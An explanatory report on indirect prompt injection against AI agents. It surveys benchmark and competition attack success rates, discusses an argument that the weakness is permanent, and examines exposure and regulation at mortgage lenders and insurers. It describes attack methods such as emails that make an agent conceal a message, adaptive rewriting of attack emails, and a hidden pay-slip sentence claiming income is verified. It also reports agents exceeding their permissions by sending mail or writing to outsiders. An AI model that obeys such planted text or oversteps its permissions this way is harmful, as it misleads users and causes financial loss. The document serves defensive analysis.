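Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. Warning the models that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about old standards that were still valid. A firm would probably do better to run the lookup first and then have a model compare the documents without seeing the register.

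None of these checks establishes whether whoever wrote a document had any authority. If a fraudster writes to say that the plumber's bank details have changed, that message contains the newest details in the file, so an agent that always uses the latest version would pay the fraudster. The firm has to confirm the change with the plumber before it records the new details as current.

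## How often do current models obey planted instructions?

Published figures for recent models range from 0% to nearly 97%. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system follows the planted instruction. The tests differ so much that a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had, and whether the developer's safeguards (the filters and checks it adds around a model) were on.

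### How a test works

AgentDojo, a widely used test from 2024, puts an agent in simulated settings that include an office and a bank. In a typical bank test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. The file also contains a planted instruction, for example to send money to another account. When the agent finishes, a short program inspects the simulated bank to see whether the agent sent that money. The program also checks whether the agent paid the user's bill, because otherwise an agent that refused every job would get a perfect security score.

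The simulated office and bank leave out many things that happen in real businesses, such as a colleague forwarding a stranger's email, a scanned invoice whose text layer differs from the picture, or a bookkeeper phoning the supplier before paying. Some of these omissions make an agent look safer than it would be at work, and others make it look less safe.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that AgentDojo also doesn't cover agents that write code or operate a screen, or test whether an attack stays hidden from the user. Chu's survey, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark that tested attacks building up over several sessions, though MemoryDojo, the memory test in the last section, now partly covers them.

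A program also can't check for effects that leave no trace. If a seller's text biases a recommendation, for example, the agent has used no forbidden tool and no record looks wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that existing evaluations mostly measure the agent's own behaviour and not whether the user then acts on its advice.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In it, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by trying to get 13 models to obey planted instructions.

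In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The participant controls part of a marketing email and has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the answer.

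Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could keep trying, and the published design describes no added filters around the models. More capable models were only slightly more likely to resist planted instructions.

The paper calls these results an upper bound because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. That seems too generous to the models, because the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results. An expert's success rate could be well above 0.5% even against the best model.

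### What developers report for newer models

Those 13 models are now old. Gray Swan has since turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and developers report their results on it in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the benchmark results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. Anthropic also tests agents that use a web browser or operate a screen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the newest browser result, and VentureBeat covered the earlier ones.

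| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Probably on | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |
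| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The Gray Swan figures for 15 attempts give the chance that at least one attempt works, averaged over scenarios. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition, which is the success rate for single attempts.

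The two companies also evidently didn't run quite the same test, so the fourfold gap between Astra and Opus 5 in the table doesn't mean that Astra is four times as vulnerable. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's results, and Astra's is a little under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. Opus 5 still looks more resistant, but OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, and Anthropic may have tested Opus 5 without them.

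In the browser, safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. A firm that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection. The Decoder describes Opus 5's zero out of 129 as a result in Anthropic's own software, which suggests that safeguards were on there too. That result is also compatible with a small failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, which they aren't, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

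How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's job. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts without safeguards, while attacks on the same model operating a screen succeeded in more than one attempt in six. The letting firm's invoice agent reads text through tools and doesn't write code or operate a screen. Reading text through tools is one of the three kinds of work in the Gray Swan benchmark, so that benchmark is probably the better guide for this agent.

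It is harder to tell how Google's models compare. Google DeepMind (2025) said that training on realistic planted instructions had significantly lowered Gemini's attack success rate. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a rate of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, compared with 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. It lists both as models with nothing built around them but doesn't give the number of attempts, so these figures are only weak evidence of how the two compare.

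### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

Many tests reuse a fixed set of attacks. This takes little effort and lets developers compare models fairly, but a new model may have learned to resist only those attacks. A real attacker whose first email fails can write a different one. Researchers call a test adaptive if the attacker can change the attack in response to the defence.

OpenAI used to report how well its models resisted known attacks arriving through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. VentureBeat notes that this test was the only coverage of prompt injection in GPT-5.5's system card. OpenAI has retired the test because recent models score almost perfectly on it. Yet in Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time.

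The measured success rate can vary a lot with the choice of attacks, even when they come from the same company. In the Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. In a Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks, the success rate against the same model was 4.7% for one attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

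Defences have the same problem as models. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Developers usually test a defence against existing attacks, but an attacker can study the finished defence before attacking.

OpenAI has since trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks that work on other models, and compared it with human attackers on a copy of the Gray Swan competition. Against GPT-5.1, the humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios.

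OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train new models to resist attacks, which makes one of its best results harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of them, so 0.21% worked. That is an 18-fold reduction, but the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks, which mostly come from people outside OpenAI, fell only about threefold. Part of the larger gain probably comes from training against GPT-Red specifically.

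The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed set of attacks. Those in OpenAI's version came from competitions held by April 2026, so nobody revised them after seeing Astra fail or succeed. A skilled attacker who could experiment on Astra directly would presumably do better than 8.5%. But Gray Swan built its original benchmark from attacks that had succeeded against some model, and many of the attacks that reach real mailboxes will be cruder.

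An outsider emailing the letting firm also gets less feedback than a competition participant, who sees the agent's response immediately. The firm's agent may not reply at all. But an attacker who knows which product the firm uses can buy the same product and practise on it.

### What happens over many attempts

Suppose each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one works is

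1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This is why a business with a public email address may worry about a rate that sounds negligible. However, real attempts aren't independent, and the formula tends to predict more successes than testers find.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
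| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, the average success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a thousand, because more attempts wouldn't help in those 99. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, putting the average into the formula gives too high an answer.

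Resending the same text is also less useful than writing something new, since a model that ignored an email once will probably ignore it again. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as they learn. The firm can also learn from these attempts, for example by blocking a sender after ten strange emails.

An attacker who doesn't care which firm they hit can send one email to 1,000 firms instead. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the average number of successes is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the firms use the same agent, the successes will cluster, with most emails fooling none of the firms and an occasional one fooling many. Such clustering is realistic, because Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several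 families of models.

### The argument that the weakness is permanent

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better training can't entirely stop models from obeying planted instructions. The NCSC's David C reached a similar view, reasoning that language models have no built-in division between instructions and data, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would apply even to a model that could separate the two perfectly.

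One example is an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent can recognise this as an outsider's claim and still be unable to decide whether to process the refund. It should do so only if the approval is real, but the email would be worded the same way if the sender had invented it.

To generalise from this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges whether a flow of information is appropriate by the norms of its setting. That judgement depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent. They apply the same five features to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about any of them, for example by claiming that the user has consented. The attacker can also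 leave these features unchanged and argue that the action serves the user, for example by saying that an important client is about to leave.

The mathematical version is short. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has set everything up. The agent can't treat them differently, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It makes a mistake with probability *p* in the attack and 1 − *p* in the honest case, and

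*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. An agent that always refuses avoids the attack but also refuses every honest request that looks the same.

### What their experiments found

One experiment tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant wasn't supposed to send any mail. When ordinary emails falsely claimed it had permission, it sent mail in about 1 of 150 scenarios. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as the attacker and used feedback on each failure to rewrite the emails, in three separate runs of up to 15 attempts per scenario. The assistant then sent mail in 96.7% of the scenarios. The attacker's first email alone worked 61.4% of the time. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini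 3 Pro.

Several features of the test made it easier for attacks to succeed. The attacking model could read the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to send mail whenever that seemed appropriate, without asking the user first. An attack also counted as successful if the assistant sent any message, even one that only confirmed receipt of a document. A 96.7% rate of sending unwanted confirmations is bad, but it doesn't show that the same emails would have caused the assistant to transfer money.

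Another experiment suggests that training against planted commands can have side effects. Meta's SecAlign is a Llama model further trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary and the email falsely claimed permission to reply, the original model sent mail 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. The false claim explains little of the failure, because the original model also sent mail 49.8% of the time without it. Both models were poor at recognizing what the user had asked for.

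The researchers also tested agents with no attacker involved. In one set of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained a request the agent was allowed to carry out and a request to write to somebody outside the company, which it wasn't allowed to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the number fell to 12 for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

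In another 300 scenarios, a user told an agent to handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had seen no earlier requests, and 7.0% of the time after seeing some legitimate ones. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, which still complied about a quarter of the time.

### Does the conclusion follow?

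The proof is correct, but it applies only when the two situations look identical, and according to the paper's appendix, such a pair may not exist in every deployment. For example, if the letting firm receives an email changing the plumber's bank details, someone can phone the plumber on a number already in the accounts. The honest and fraudulent cases then look different, so the proof no longer applies.

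Nothing in the proof is specific to language models either. A bookkeeper who receives a perfect forgery and can't check it has the same problem, and businesses have long handled it by requiring checks for some decisions and accepting mistakes in others. The two kinds of error also rarely do equal harm. Refusing to change bank details based on an email might delay an honest plumber's payment by a day, while accepting a false change could lose the whole amount. An agent that always refuses satisfies the equation but may still be the right choice for that task.

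The experiments don't show that the problem is permanent either, because most of the failures were avoidable. In the test with the 96.7% result, the user's real instruction didn't authorise the assistant to send mail. A rule that only the user's own messages can grant permission would have given the right answer every time, but it would also have blocked some genuine approvals that arrived by email. In the test with two requests, the newer GPT model overstepped about half as often as the older one, and one extra sentence from the user fixed the problem for two of the three models.

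An agent that has to act alone on claims it can't check will sometimes be wrong, however good the model is. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this to become more common as agents gain independence. Their forecast is plausible, but it depends on whether businesses also give their agents more ways to check what they read.

Newer models have improved at resisting the attacks in current benchmarks. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8, and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI tested agents on a simulated browsing task with a message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol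 followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, so Sol's rate is far from typical.

The improvement hasn't been steady. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test Opus 5 or Astra, so their 96.7% figure may not hold for the newest models.

The benchmarks and the permanence argument also partly concern different kinds of attack. In Gray Swan's scenarios, the harmful action was always clearly against the user's interests, so a sufficiently careful model could in principle reject every attack. But the agent would be right to act on the refund email if the department head really had approved the payment, and a model can't find that out by reading the email more carefully.

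## Where are mortgage lenders and insurers exposed?

Mortgage lenders and insurers make decisions from documents that often come from people who want a particular answer. A borrower sends the pay slips that show what she can afford, and the garage that hopes to repair a car estimates the cost. The right response to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email depended on whether a claim in it was true, and lenders and insurers routinely handle claims like that.

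Neither the incidents and studies described so far nor the regulators' documents and trade articles discussed below include a confirmed case of a planted instruction working at a mortgage lender or insurer. The exposure is therefore an inference from how these firms handle documents. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because victims may mistake such an attack for ordinary fraud.

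Job applications offer a rough comparison, since the sender has a similar motive. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about one CV in 1,400 contained a hidden command. If mortgage applicants did the same, a lender with 10,000 applications a year would receive about seven. The number may well be lower, because lying to a mortgage lender is a federal crime in the US and few borrowers send out dozens of applications, but a borrower also has more money at stake than a job applicant, which could raise it.

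### How much of the reading AI does

In a survey by the consultancy Stratmor Group, 38% of mortgage lenders reported using AI and machine learning in 2024, up from 15% in 2023 (cited in Alba, 2026, *AI in mortgages*, an article for the American Bankers Association). The share is probably higher now. But machine learning includes statistical models that never read documents, such as those that predict late payments, so the survey doesn't show how many lenders have agents reading borrowers' files.

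The survey also found that 48% of lenders used "bots" for tasks like ordering appraisals. Such bots usually follow a fixed script, so a sentence in a pay slip can't give them new instructions.

Alba lists AI tools that copy borrowers' details into application forms, process bank statements and tax forms, check for forged documents, and review the papers for closing, the day the sale is completed. He is urging banks to adopt AI, and he writes that "at minimum" they are evaluating such tools in test environments. His list therefore shows which tools lenders can buy, but most lenders may not be using them on real loans.

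The best official account of AI use by insurers is a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state insurance regulators. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (December 2023) describes AI techniques as in use at every stage of insurance, including pricing, claims and fraud detection. It gives no adoption rate and doesn't show how often an agent reads a claimant's documents and acts on them. It was published before most firms had heard of AI agents.

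### One loan file, from application to closing

Suppose a nurse wants to borrow $320,000 to buy a $400,000 house. She applies through a mortgage broker, who collects her documents and earns a fee if the loan goes through. The table shows how her file moves through a lender that uses AI at each step.

| Document | Who wrote it | Who could have altered it on the way | Automated step that reads it | What that step can change |
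|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | The borrower, often with the broker's help | The broker | Software that fills in the loan record | Her recorded income, job and debts |
| Bank statements | The bank | The borrower or the broker | Document processing | Her recorded savings, and which deposits she has to explain |
| Pay slips | The employer or its payroll company | The borrower or the broker | Income calculation | Her monthly income, and so how much she can borrow |
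| Appraisal | An appraiser whom the lender hires | Anyone who forwards a copy | Appraisal review | The recorded value of the house, and whether a person checks it |
| Title papers | A title company, working from public records | Anyone who forwards them | Review of the closing papers | Whether an old debt secured on the house counts as cleared |
| Payment instructions | The title company, the seller or the seller's lender | A broker, estate agent or borrower who forwards them, or a criminal in one of their email accounts | Review of the closing papers, or preparation of the payment | The account that receives the money |

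The table is illustrative, and real lenders differ. Alba describes AI tools for the application, bank statements, income documents and closing papers. He doesn't mention AI that reads appraisals or prepares payments, so the entries for those tasks are guesses about where a lender might use it.

The bank and the employer have no interest in whether the nurse gets her loan, but their documents reach the lender through her and her broker, who both do. If the lender gets the statement directly from the bank, neither she nor the broker handles it, and a planted instruction would have to come from someone whose text appears on the statement. A payer could plant one, because bank statements often print a short reference that the payer typed. The reference leaves little room for an instruction, but it is still free text written by an outsider, like an entry in a form.

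With the appraisal, more people stand to gain. The nurse's loan is 80% of the price:

$320,000 ÷ $400,000 = 80%

If the house is really worth $376,000, the loan is about 85% of its value:

$320,000 ÷ $376,000 ≈ 85.1%

US lenders commonly require mortgage insurance when a loan exceeds 80% of the home's value, so the lower value would cost the nurse money and might end the sale. The seller, the estate agents and the broker all want the higher number. An AI agent could also copy the appraiser's $400,000 correctly but mislead the lender by leaving out a note that the foundations need an engineer's inspection. A check that only compares the summary's figures with the report's would miss that omission.

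Title papers show who owns the house and who else has a claim on it, such as a tax office that the seller hasn't paid. Part of the purchase money normally pays off such debts. If the review wrongly marks a debt as paid, the seller keeps that money, and someone else may have a stronger claim on the house than the lender. The closing papers can also contain the seller's payoff letter, which may be genuine but out of date.

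### Payments to the wrong account

Business email compromise is the most expensive known problem in this part of the file, and it does not require a planted instruction. A criminal breaks into or imitates an email account that the victim trusts and asks for money. In a house sale, the criminal might read an estate agent's mail for weeks, learn the amount and the closing date, and then send new bank details in the agent's name the day before closing.

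Victims reported $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, according to a brochure from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only investment fraud cost more. CyberScoop puts the total at almost $3.05 billion and reports that most of it moved by wire transfer, which is how Americans usually pay for houses.

The $3 billion total covers every kind of business, so only part of it can be stolen house deposits. The American Land Title Association, the trade body for title companies, says in *Real Estate, Email Fraud Drive Billions in Losses, FBI Reports* (2026) that losses tied to property sales and email scams surged again in 2025.

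Payment diversion is much older than AI agents, and it works because a person believes an email. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first in its 25 years to include a section on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts losses from AI-enabled fraud of all kinds at nearly $893 million, from 22,364 complaints. Even if all of that were business email compromise, it would be only about 29% of the $3.05 billion lost that way. Some victims won't have known that a criminal used AI, so the real share could be larger. The section covers fraudsters' use of AI rather than fraud against a victim's AI agent.

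An agent that copies the newest bank details from an email thread into a payment form could make this old fraud easier, because the employee who approves the payment never sees the slightly odd email that contained them. An agent could also make the fraud harder if the lender has it compare the new account number with one that somebody has already confirmed by phone, and stop when they differ.

### An insurance claim, from first notice to payment

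Imagine that a delivery driver reverses into another car. The other motorist wants the delivery company's insurer to pay for repairs and for treatment of a sore neck. If the insurer uses an agent throughout, the claim might go like this:

1. The motorist reports the accident on the insurer's website, which insurers call the first notice of loss. The agent opens a claim and sends it either to a fast queue or to an investigator. The description box has the same weakness as any other free-text field on a public form.
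2. The garage emails a repair estimate and the clinic emails a medical report. The agent copies out the costs and summarises the injury.
3. The agent checks the claim against the policy. The insurer wrote the policy, so the motorist can't plant anything there, though the agent might open last year's version.
4. The insurer sets a reserve, which is the money it puts aside for what the claim will probably cost. A summary that makes the injury sound permanent will raise it.
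5. A claims handler approves an amount, usually after reading the agent's summary. For a small claim, the insurer may let software approve it.
6. The insurer pays the motorist, the garage or the clinic, using bank details that they supplied.

Nearly everyone who writes a document for this file has a financial interest in how the insurer reads it. The garage earns more if the agent accepts that a scratched bumper needs replacing. The clinic earns more from 12 sessions of treatment than from four. The motorist and any lawyer taking a percentage of the settlement benefit if the summary omits the medical report's mention of neck pain before the accident. The delivery driver wants to avoid blame, so his statement may weaken the motorist's claim.

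Much of the slanted wording in insurance claims is ordinary advocacy, such as a garage describing damage as severe, and claims handlers expect some exaggeration. But exaggeration can cost the insurer as much as a hidden instruction to leave out a claimant's earlier neck pain, and a system that looks only for instructions won't catch it.

Small changes could also go unnoticed for a long time. If an insurer handles 40,000 small claims a year, and tilted estimates add $400 to 2% of them, it loses

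40,000 × 0.02 × $400 = $320,000

No single claim in that example would justify an investigation. The insurer would notice the change only by comparing approved amounts across many claims, perhaps garage by garage.

### A broker's submission, from email to quote

A business that wants insurance often uses a broker, who emails the details to several insurers in a package called a submission. For a delivery company with 20 vans, the submission might contain an application form, a list of vehicles and drivers, and a loss history (a record of past claims). The company's previous insurers wrote the loss history, but the broker or the customer usually passes it on, and both want a low price.

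An agent at the insurer might sort the day's submissions, discard those for businesses that the insurer doesn't cover, copy the figures into a pricing program and write a summary for the underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price. A biased reading of a submission can therefore affect both whether the underwriter sees it and the price.

Suppose the company's claims over five years came to $180,000, an average of $36,000 a year. If the insurer wants claims to use up 60% of the premium, a very simple calculation gives

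$36,000 ÷ 0.6 = $60,000

One accident accounted for $90,000 of the claims. If the agent leaves it out, the yearly average falls to $18,000 and the premium to

$18,000 ÷ 0.6 = $30,000

Real pricing is less sensitive than this. An underwriter combines a customer's own record with the experience of similar businesses, partly because one accident is weak evidence of future losses. Still, the sender probably gains more by omitting something from the loss history than from any other document in the submission.

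Here too, the broker's covering email could mislead the agent without containing a command. It could describe the accident as a one-off that the underwriter should disregard, and a person might find that argument reasonable. But if the agent accepts the argument and drops the accident from its summary without saying so, the underwriter never gets to judge the argument. A fixed rule that copies every past claim into the pricing program would prevent this particular mistake, whatever the email said.

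The underwriter can request the loss history directly from the previous insurers. That would expose a forged history and bypass anything the broker or customer had added to the file. But an insurer that buys an agent to produce quotes faster may be reluctant to wait for a reply.

### A forged salary and a planted sentence in the same pay slip

Suppose the nurse's pay slip has both a false salary and a hidden sentence telling any AI reader that the lender has already verified her income. Lenders have good checks for false salaries, but most of them don't look for hidden text.

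| Check | Forged salary | Hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tax records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Catches it if the false salary covers a past tax year | Misses it |
| Call to the employer | Catches an invented job, and a false salary if the employer will confirm pay | Misses it |
| Inspection of the file for signs of editing | May catch it | May catch it |
| Comparison with other loan files | May catch a forger who reuses a template | May catch a sentence that appears in several files |
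| A person reading the page | May notice an unlikely figure | Misses it if the text is invisible |
| Comparison of the text layer with the page image | Misses it if both show the same figure | Catches text that isn't on the page |

The first two checks are already part of American mortgage lending. Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders, sets rules for the loans it will accept. Its rules refer to IRS Form 4506-C, which borrowers use to let the lender obtain their tax records. Fannie Mae's *Selling and Servicing Policy Archives* show that in June 2026 it clarified that another form, 8821, may be an acceptable alternative. In October it removed specific methods for verifying employment verbally, to give lenders more flexibility.

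These checks work because the information comes from someone other than the borrower. A tax record showing $77,000 contradicts a pay slip that implies $95,000, whatever an AI agent has been led to say about the pay slip. The hidden sentence would therefore have little effect if the lender's software ordered tax records for every application. But if the agent decides which applications need them, the sentence might lead it to skip the check that would have exposed the discrepancy.

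A newer approach searches for patterns across files. FedScoop's *Fannie Mae partners with Palantir on mortgage fraud detection tech* describes a plan to use software from the data-analysis company Palantir to find fraud in loan packages before they reach Fannie Mae. Fannie Mae's chief executive, Priscilla Almodovar, said the software had found fraud in four real loan files in 10 seconds, a job that could take human investigators about two months. Four files is a very small test, and the article doesn't report how often the software wrongly flags honest borrowers or mention planted instructions. A planted sentence could in principle also mislead any fraud software that relies on a language model to read documents.

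Insurers have similar checks. An adjuster, who assesses damage for the insurer, can inspect the car and find that the bumper is only scratched. A nurse who reviews medical bills can see that 12 sessions is a lot for a mild injury. Both catch false or inflated claims, but they normally review only the claims sent to them. If an agent sends a claim to the fast queue instead, it skips their review even though no one has overruled them.

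### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a letter dated 8 April, took effect on 6 August. It applies to lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae and to servicers that collect payments for it. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026) confirms that the framework covers AI run by vendors and subcontractors as well as a lender's own systems.

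The letter's April text requires written policies on how the lender develops, uses and maintains AI and how it measures and manages the risks. Someone must be responsible for these policies and review them at least once a year. The lender must hold its vendors to standards that are at least as protective. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose what kinds of AI it uses, why and how it uses them, and which safeguards it has. Fannie Mae's *Servicing Policy Communications* lists an update to the letter on 21 October 2026, so a lender should work from the newer version.

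The April letter doesn't cover planted instructions or how an agent should treat a borrower's documents. A lender could probably write a policy that satisfies the letter without considering either. The duty to disclose safeguards is more useful, because a lender whose agent reads pay slips would have to explain what protects the agent.

The letter also requires lenders to follow Fannie Mae's *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement*, which has more specific rules. In the 2025 edition, Fannie Mae told companies to limit users to the information they need, and to review access at least yearly for "non-human" accounts as well as human ones. An agent's account seems to count as non-human. If so, a lender already has to ask whether the software that reads pay slips also needs to open every other borrower's file. The edition also requires logs detailed enough to identify what users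 did, which would help after an attack. Outside specialists must try to break in every year, but the edition doesn't say they must try planted text.

Fannie Mae has since added a section on AI, which companies must implement by 18 January 2027. The new edition calls AI "super intelligence" and says the change of name doesn't alter the requirements.

Companies must report a cybersecurity incident to Fannie Mae within 36 hours of identifying it, or of reasonably concluding that one may have occurred. The definition covers unauthorised changes to confidential information as well as its loss, and business email compromise is one of the examples. An instruction that led an agent to alter a borrower's recorded income would therefore probably count, even if no data left the company. It is less clear whether a misleading summary would count if no records changed.

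Freddie Mac, the other big government-controlled buyer of mortgages, announced its own AI rules in *Servicing Updates* (2025), and they took effect on 3 March 2026. HousingWire reports that they cover vendors' tools for document processing, fraud detection and customer communications. In *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, the law firm Cooley finds Freddie Mac's rules more demanding than Fannie Mae's. Freddie Mac requires lenders to assess their AI for specific kinds of attack, monitor it for declining performance, divide responsibilities among staff and carry out regular internal and external audits.

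Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* lists data poisoning and adversarial inputs among the threats that Freddie Mac wants lenders to assess. An instruction hidden in a pay slip would count as an adversarial input, though not as data poisoning in the strict sense, so a lender that sells loans to Freddie Mac has a fairly clear duty to consider planted instructions.

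Cooley notes that lenders must cover losses that their use of AI causes Freddie Mac. If a vendor's document reader follows an instruction hidden in a borrower's document and Freddie Mac loses money on the loan, the lender may have to pay and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

Vendors have begun to sell help with these rules. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* reports that TRUE, a company with an AI product for lenders, advises them to keep evidence of where each extracted figure came from, who or what checked it, whether anybody changed it, and how it reached the loan record. This goes further than the wording of Fannie Mae's April letter, and TRUE benefits if lenders think they need it. It is still good advice for tracing a wrong income to a particular pay slip. It would help less with the appraiser's missing note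 about the foundations, because there is no extracted figure to trace.

### Data-security law

Alba points out that no federal regulation deals specifically with banks' use of AI, but general security rules still apply. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires US financial firms to protect customers' information, and the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies this requirement to many firms that aren't banks, including independent mortgage lenders and brokers. These firms must have a written security programme based on a risk assessment, limit each user's access to what the job requires, record what users do, and oversee their service providers. If someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without permission, the firm must tell the Commission within 30 days of discovering it.

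These duties cover data theft much better than wrong decisions. A lender would have to give notice if its agent emailed 600 loan files to a stranger. It wouldn't have to if a hidden sentence led the agent to accept a false income, because nobody's information would be exposed, although the lender could lose far more money.

New York's cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, covers firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, including many insurers and mortgage lenders. It counts even an unsuccessful attempt to misuse an information system as a cybersecurity event, so a planted instruction would seem to qualify even if the agent ignored it. But firms have to report only more serious incidents to the department, such as one reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of their normal operations, and they have 72 hours to do so. A single hidden instruction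 in a claim would rarely meet that test. If most such attempts go unreported, the department can't easily tell how common they are.

State regulators may start asking about AI more directly. The September newsletter from the law firm Ballard Spahr, *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), notes that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors has released an AI framework for state examiners.

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

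US states regulate insurance, so the NAIC's bulletin takes effect only where a state adopts it. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance.

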